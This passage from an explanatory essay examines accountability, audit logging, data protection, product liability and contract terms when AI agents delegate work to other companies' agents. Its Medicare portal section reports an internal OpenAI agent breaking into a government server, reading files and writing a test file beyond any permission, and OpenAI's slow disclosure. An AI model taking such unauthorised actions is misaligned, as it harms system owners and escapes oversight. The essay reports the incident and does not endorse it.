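The compliance firm could let an auditor read its log under a confidentiality agreement and answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent searched for every supplier on both lists. The importer would get a yes or no, and the firm's method and other clients would stay private. The importer or the auditor should choose which tasks to examine, because the firm would be tempted to offer its best ones.

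An auditor that arrives four months later may find that the log is gone. To prevent this, the firm could put an encrypted copy in escrow with a third party after each task. The two companies agree in advance when that party may open it, for example after a blocked payment. The firm has to deposit the copy before anyone knows which supplier will cause trouble. The importer should also keep the log's last hash, so that it can tell if the firm and the third party later replace the copy.

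Third, the firm can reveal single entries. It gives the importer a hash of every entry when the task ends. If a dispute arises about Example Timber, the firm shows the entries for that supplier, and the importer checks them against the hashes. The firm must add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise the importer could guess the hidden entries and test each guess against the hash, since an entry like "Example Timber, EU list, no match" has few plausible alternatives.

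Some software already keeps hashes in place of sensitive text. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes receipts that hold only a hash of each message. If the importer and the compliance firm later disagree about what the importer asked for, either side can produce the message and compare it with the receipt. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines, and a proposal for it, Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, recommends referring to prompts (instructions for models) by their hash to avoid logging them in full. Both methods keep private text out of the records, but a database search won't appear in them unless someone logs it too.

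All of these arrangements require the firm to keep detailed records for months, while data protection rules push it to collect less data and delete it sooner. Nian and colleagues suggest recording only what the relevant rules require, and redacting and encrypting the records, but they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. The two companies would have to agree in their contract on the retention period and the conditions for access, unless the law gives the importer a right to the evidence.

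An auditor may also need records from more than one company. Nian and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, asking how several parties that each hold part of the record could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it. If Example Timber's invoice was one of the 35 in Russian or Arabic, the compliance firm's log can show that the agent searched both lists for a name, but only the translation firm's records may show how its agent arrived at that spelling of the name.

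## Who answers for a hidden delegate's failure

Suppose the translation firm's records show that its agent misspelled Example Timber's name, so the compliance agent searched for a company that doesn't exist. The importer now knows what went wrong, but its payment is still blocked, it has a lawyer's bill, and it hasn't received the timber.

Accountability can mean finding the party responsible for a failure, getting an explanation of it, or getting a remedy such as compensation. The importer could get any of these without the others. If the compliance firm has agreed by contract to pay €5,000 for every missed match, the importer can collect the money without learning what happened. If the translation firm admits the mistake but has gone bankrupt, the importer knows who was responsible and has an explanation, but gets no remedy.

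Four companies could end up bearing some of the loss:

| Company | How it may have contributed | Its legal tie to the importer |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Relied on a result it hadn't checked | None needed, since it already bears the loss |
| Compliance firm | Hired the translator and reported a clean result | A contract, if the two companies made one |
| Translation firm | Misspelled the name | None, because its contract is with the compliance firm |
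| Model provider | Supplied a model that handles Russian names badly | None, unless the importer is also its customer |

The importer may also have to answer to the authorities. Sanctions law binds the company that pays the supplier, even if it hired a screening firm. US authorities can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations without proving fault. The EU regulation that froze assets over Russia's actions against Ukraine excuses a company that didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. An importer whose agent had picked an unknown screening firm a few seconds earlier might struggle to meet that test.

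The compliance firm is the easiest company for the importer to hold liable. In most legal systems, a company that sells a service is responsible for the subcontractors it uses, so the importer wouldn't have to prove which agent made the mistake. Recovering losses from the translation firm or the model provider is harder, because courts in many countries rarely award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the company at fault.

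### A company's own chatbot

Courts have had less trouble when a company's own software makes the mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger whose grandmother had died that customers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket date. The airline's policy didn't allow such claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The passenger won even though Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

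By the same reasoning, the compliance firm would answer to the importer for its own agent, however opaque that agent is. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case involved no second company.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software employers had used to screen applicants. A federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court had not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. No published decision appears to settle who pays when one company's AI agent hires another company's agent and the second agent fails.

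### The Medicare portal

Unlike those two claimants, the Australian government did not know whose software it was dealing with when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, on June 19, 2026, Australian time.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Then it found that the Medicare portal's public reporting interface would carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

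OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after recording it, the team emailed the government agency that runs the portal, using an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19.

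Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short".

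This case shows how much outsiders can depend on an operator to find out that anything has happened, although it did not involve A2A and the government was not a client of the agent's operator. Until OpenAI sent its email, the government didn't know there was a responsible party to look for. Afterwards, it could test part of OpenAI's explanation because the agent had acted on the government's own server. The agency's security team searched its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. The importer has no such logs of a hidden translation agent's work.

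### Laws that give a client a view

Some laws require companies to let their clients see how a service is provided. The broadest is data protection law, which applies here if the invoices contain personal data, such as the names of sole traders or sales staff. If the compliance firm handles this data on the importer's behalf, the importer is the "controller", the compliance firm is a "processor" and the translation firm is another processor further down the chain.

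Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires the importer and the compliance firm to have a written contract, which can be electronic. Under that contract, the firm must give the importer all the information needed to show that the firm meets its duties under the article, and must allow inspections by the importer or an auditor the importer appoints. When the service ends, the firm must delete or return the data, as the importer chooses, unless a law requires it to keep a copy.

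The firm may hire another processor only with the importer's written authorisation, which can be general or specific to one named company. With a general authorisation, the firm must announce any new processor in advance so that the importer can object. It must also impose the same data protection duties on that processor, and it remains fully liable to the importer if the processor breaks them.

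In *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, goes further and expects controllers to have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain readily available at all times. A2A has no field for these details, so the compliance firm would have to supply them separately. An agent that picks a translator within seconds also leaves the importer no time to object. The practical solution is for the importer to approve a list of translation firms beforehand and the compliance agent to choose only from that list.

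These rights concern the handling of personal data. An inspector could find out that the translation firm had received the invoices, but Article 28 doesn't entitle the importer to audit how well the agent matches names.

Financial firms have wider rights. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, would cover the importer's bank if the bank used the compliance agent for its own payments. For technology services that support a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisors unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract the service and on what conditions. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting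 its own legal duties.

So a bank's auditors could be allowed to inspect a compliance agent that the importer cannot, even though the bank and the importer use the same A2A interface. A supplier that already has to give banks this access may find it easy to offer some of it to other clients.

The EU's AI Act works differently, because its strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Screening suppliers against sanctions lists doesn't appear among the high-risk uses, so the importer probably can't rely on these rules. If an employer's agent sent applications to another company's ranking agent, however, several duties would apply along the chain:

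- The company that provides the ranking system needs a written agreement with the suppliers of the models, tools and services it builds in. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act.
- The system must record events automatically. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. With a remote agent, most of those logs would be under the provider's control.
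- A rejected applicant can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

The last of these is a right to an explanation, but the Act doesn't give the applicant compensation. The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. In July 2026, an EU law known as the AI omnibus postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

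### Disclosure and compensation under product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable to pay compensation for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original wording excluded products launched on December 9, but a correction in May 2026 included them. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive also covers cloud services, which would probably include a remote agent.

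The importer can't claim under the directive, though, because it covers only natural persons, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and loss of data that isn't for professional use. The importer is a company, and a blocked payment isn't one of these harms.

Suppose instead that a family's assistant sends 10,000 photos over A2A to a remote agent for sorting, and the agent corrupts the files. The family can sue the company that developed the remote agent or sells it under its own name. If a defective component, such as the model, caused the fault, the component's manufacturer may also be liable. In that case, the family can claim the full amount from either company. Neither company can exclude this liability in its terms of service.

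The family would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect destroyed the photos, which is hard to do from outside. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, its link to the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that what it needs to prove is likely. The company can present evidence to rebut either presumption.

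The disclosure rule covers evidence that the company has. An operator that never logged its agent's actions has little to disclose, so it might avoid the presumption for withholding evidence. But if the family relied on the presumption for technical complexity, the operator would have no logs to rebut it with. This gives operators some reason to keep records, though probably less than a direct duty to log would.

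Several other rules help people who don't know which company harmed them. If the family can't identify a liable company in the EU, it can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable. This rule can also cover online platforms where consumers buy from traders, which might one day include marketplaces for agents. The three-year period for bringing a claim doesn't start until the family knows, or should know, which company is liable. In most cases the right to compensation expires ten years after the product came on the market.

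It is less clear whether the maker of the family's assistant is liable for the remote agent. A manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, including those whose connection it authorises or consents to. A maker that approves ten photo agents would find it hard to deny consent, while one whose assistant contacts any agent on the web might have a better argument. If courts accepted that argument, the directive could discourage makers from vetting agents, which protects users.

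A directive also needs national laws to take effect between private parties, and many countries were late in passing them. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished, twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

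Germany published its product liability law on October 27, 2026. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, such as suppliers and software providers. In the photo case, a court could order the remote agent's subcontractor to hand over its records. The subcontractor may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and refusing doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. If secrets do come before the court, the judge can have an expert examine material such as source code and let only the opposing side's lawyers see it. An operator and its client could arrange a similar confidential audit themselves.

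Companies might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have made fault easier to prove for businesses as well as individuals, though its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. Micallef Grimaud (2026) notes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that, without the directive, liability for harm from AI rests mainly on national law. For the importer, that means relying on its contract with the compliance firm.

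### What a contract can require

A contract can give the importer many of the rights that the protocol and the law do not. But contract terms work poorly when the purchasing agent picks a compliance agent at run time and no person negotiates them.

| Term | What a negotiated contract might require | What happens with a run-time choice |
|---|---|---|
| Named models | The firm uses only the models listed in an annex | The importer gets whatever model the firm runs that day |
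| Notice of changes | The firm gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model or the list source | Notice is useless for a task that takes an hour |
| Approved subcontractors | The firm hires only translators on a list | The importer can forbid sub-delegation but may not notice a breach |
| Log retention | The firm keeps every search for two years | The firm's own policy applies, if it has one |
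| Audits | An auditor may inspect the records once a year and after any missed match | An audit costs far more than a €10 screening |
| Indemnity | The firm pays for losses up to €500,000 and carries insurance | Standard terms may cap payment at the fee |

The importer could strengthen the log and audit terms with a clause that treats a missing log as a missed search. The firm would then have to prove it had done the search, much as a manufacturer has to rebut a presumption under the product liability directive. Like a warranty, the clause would also signal quality.

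The indemnity matters most when a loss is much larger than the price of the service. Many software contracts limit liability to the fees of the past twelve months. For an importer that sends one €10 batch a month, the limit would be €120. Raising it to €500,000 would make each screening more expensive, but the importer could decide whether the protection was worth the higher price.

A run-time choice doesn't necessarily leave the companies without a contract. In most countries, software can conclude a binding contract for a company, and the importer may therefore be bound by terms that its agent accepted and nobody at the importer read. The purchasing agent could use this to its advantage by refusing to send any files until it receives acceptable terms. An A2A extension could carry them, for example like this:

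```json
{
  "legalEntity": "Example Compliance Ltd",
  "governingLaw": "Ireland",
  "liabilityLimitEur": 50000,
  "insuranceCertificate": "(signed by the insurer)",
  "subcontractors": ["Example Translation Ltd"],
  "logRetentionDays": 730,
  "missingLogCountsAsFailure": true
}
```

The format is invented. It would replace negotiation with a choice among posted offers, which is how people buy most things. It would also require the firm to state which company is responsible for the agent, which an agent card can omit because its provider field is optional.

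A legal name is of little use if the company has no money. Someone could set up a company with a few thousand euros, sell screenings for a year and close it after the first large claim. A certificate signed by the insurer helps because the insurer pays claims and has its own reasons to check the firm. Lawmakers see the same problem with products from abroad. When the German parliament passed the new product liability law, it made a non-binding request that the government examine a privately funded compensation scheme and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

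### Should the client or the operator pay?

Suppose the compliance agent wrongly flags a supplier, the importer's purchasing agent cancels the supplier's orders as a result, and the supplier loses €40,000. The supplier did nothing wrong and has no contract with the compliance firm.

Under strict client liability, the importer would have to pay even if it had chosen the compliance agent carefully. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, supports a rule of this kind by analogy with employment, where an employer pays for harm its employees cause at work whether or not the employer was at fault. The supplier could claim from the importer, which it knows, instead of a compliance firm it may never have heard of, and wouldn't have to find out which model or subcontractor made the mistake. The importer, which decided to delegate and benefits from doing so, would have a reason to use vetted agents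 and have someone review a cancellation before it takes effect.

JPMorgan Chase has taken a similar position. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank warned on October 13, 2026, that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any financial losses. The rule clearly benefits the bank, but the customer decides whether to hand over a password, and the bank doesn't choose the agent.

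Client liability makes the moral hazard worse. If the importer always paid and couldn't recover the money, the compliance firm would have even less reason to make its agent check a second record before flagging a common name.

Operator liability puts the cost on the company that controls the model, the tools and the logs. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members made a related argument about AI companies in a European Parliament debate in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, wanted the Commission to bring back the withdrawn directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another Socialist, Brando Benifei, about the case for new rules and the difficulty of assigning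 responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

These proposals are mainly about companies that develop AI. The compliance firm may only rent a model, but it wrote the prompt, chose the sanctions data and hired the translator. It could prevent most screening errors more easily than the model's developer could.

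Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, opposed new liability rules in the same debate, arguing that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the supplier would get no compensation under the Act. A better objection is that an operator often can't see what is at stake. The compliance firm charges €10 whether the importer uses a flag to start a phone call or to cancel €40,000 of orders. Only the importer knows which it will do, and only it can add a human review before cancelling. If the operator had to cover losses from every possible use, it would raise its price for everyone or refuse the work.

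The supplier should therefore be able to claim from either company, and the two should then divide the loss according to what each could have prevented. The importer should bear more if it ignored a warning that the match was uncertain, and the compliance firm should bear more if it can't produce a record of its search, because only it could have kept one. EU product liability law already lets injured people claim in full from any liable company, which can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. This approach would extend that rule to financial losses and to companies as victims, which would require new legislation in many countries.

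It would also leave the importer with the whole loss whenever the operator had disappeared or had no money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks" for actions that are hard to undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. The purchasing agent would then have to stop before cancelling the orders, unless the compliance firm had agreed to cover the loss and shown that it had the money.
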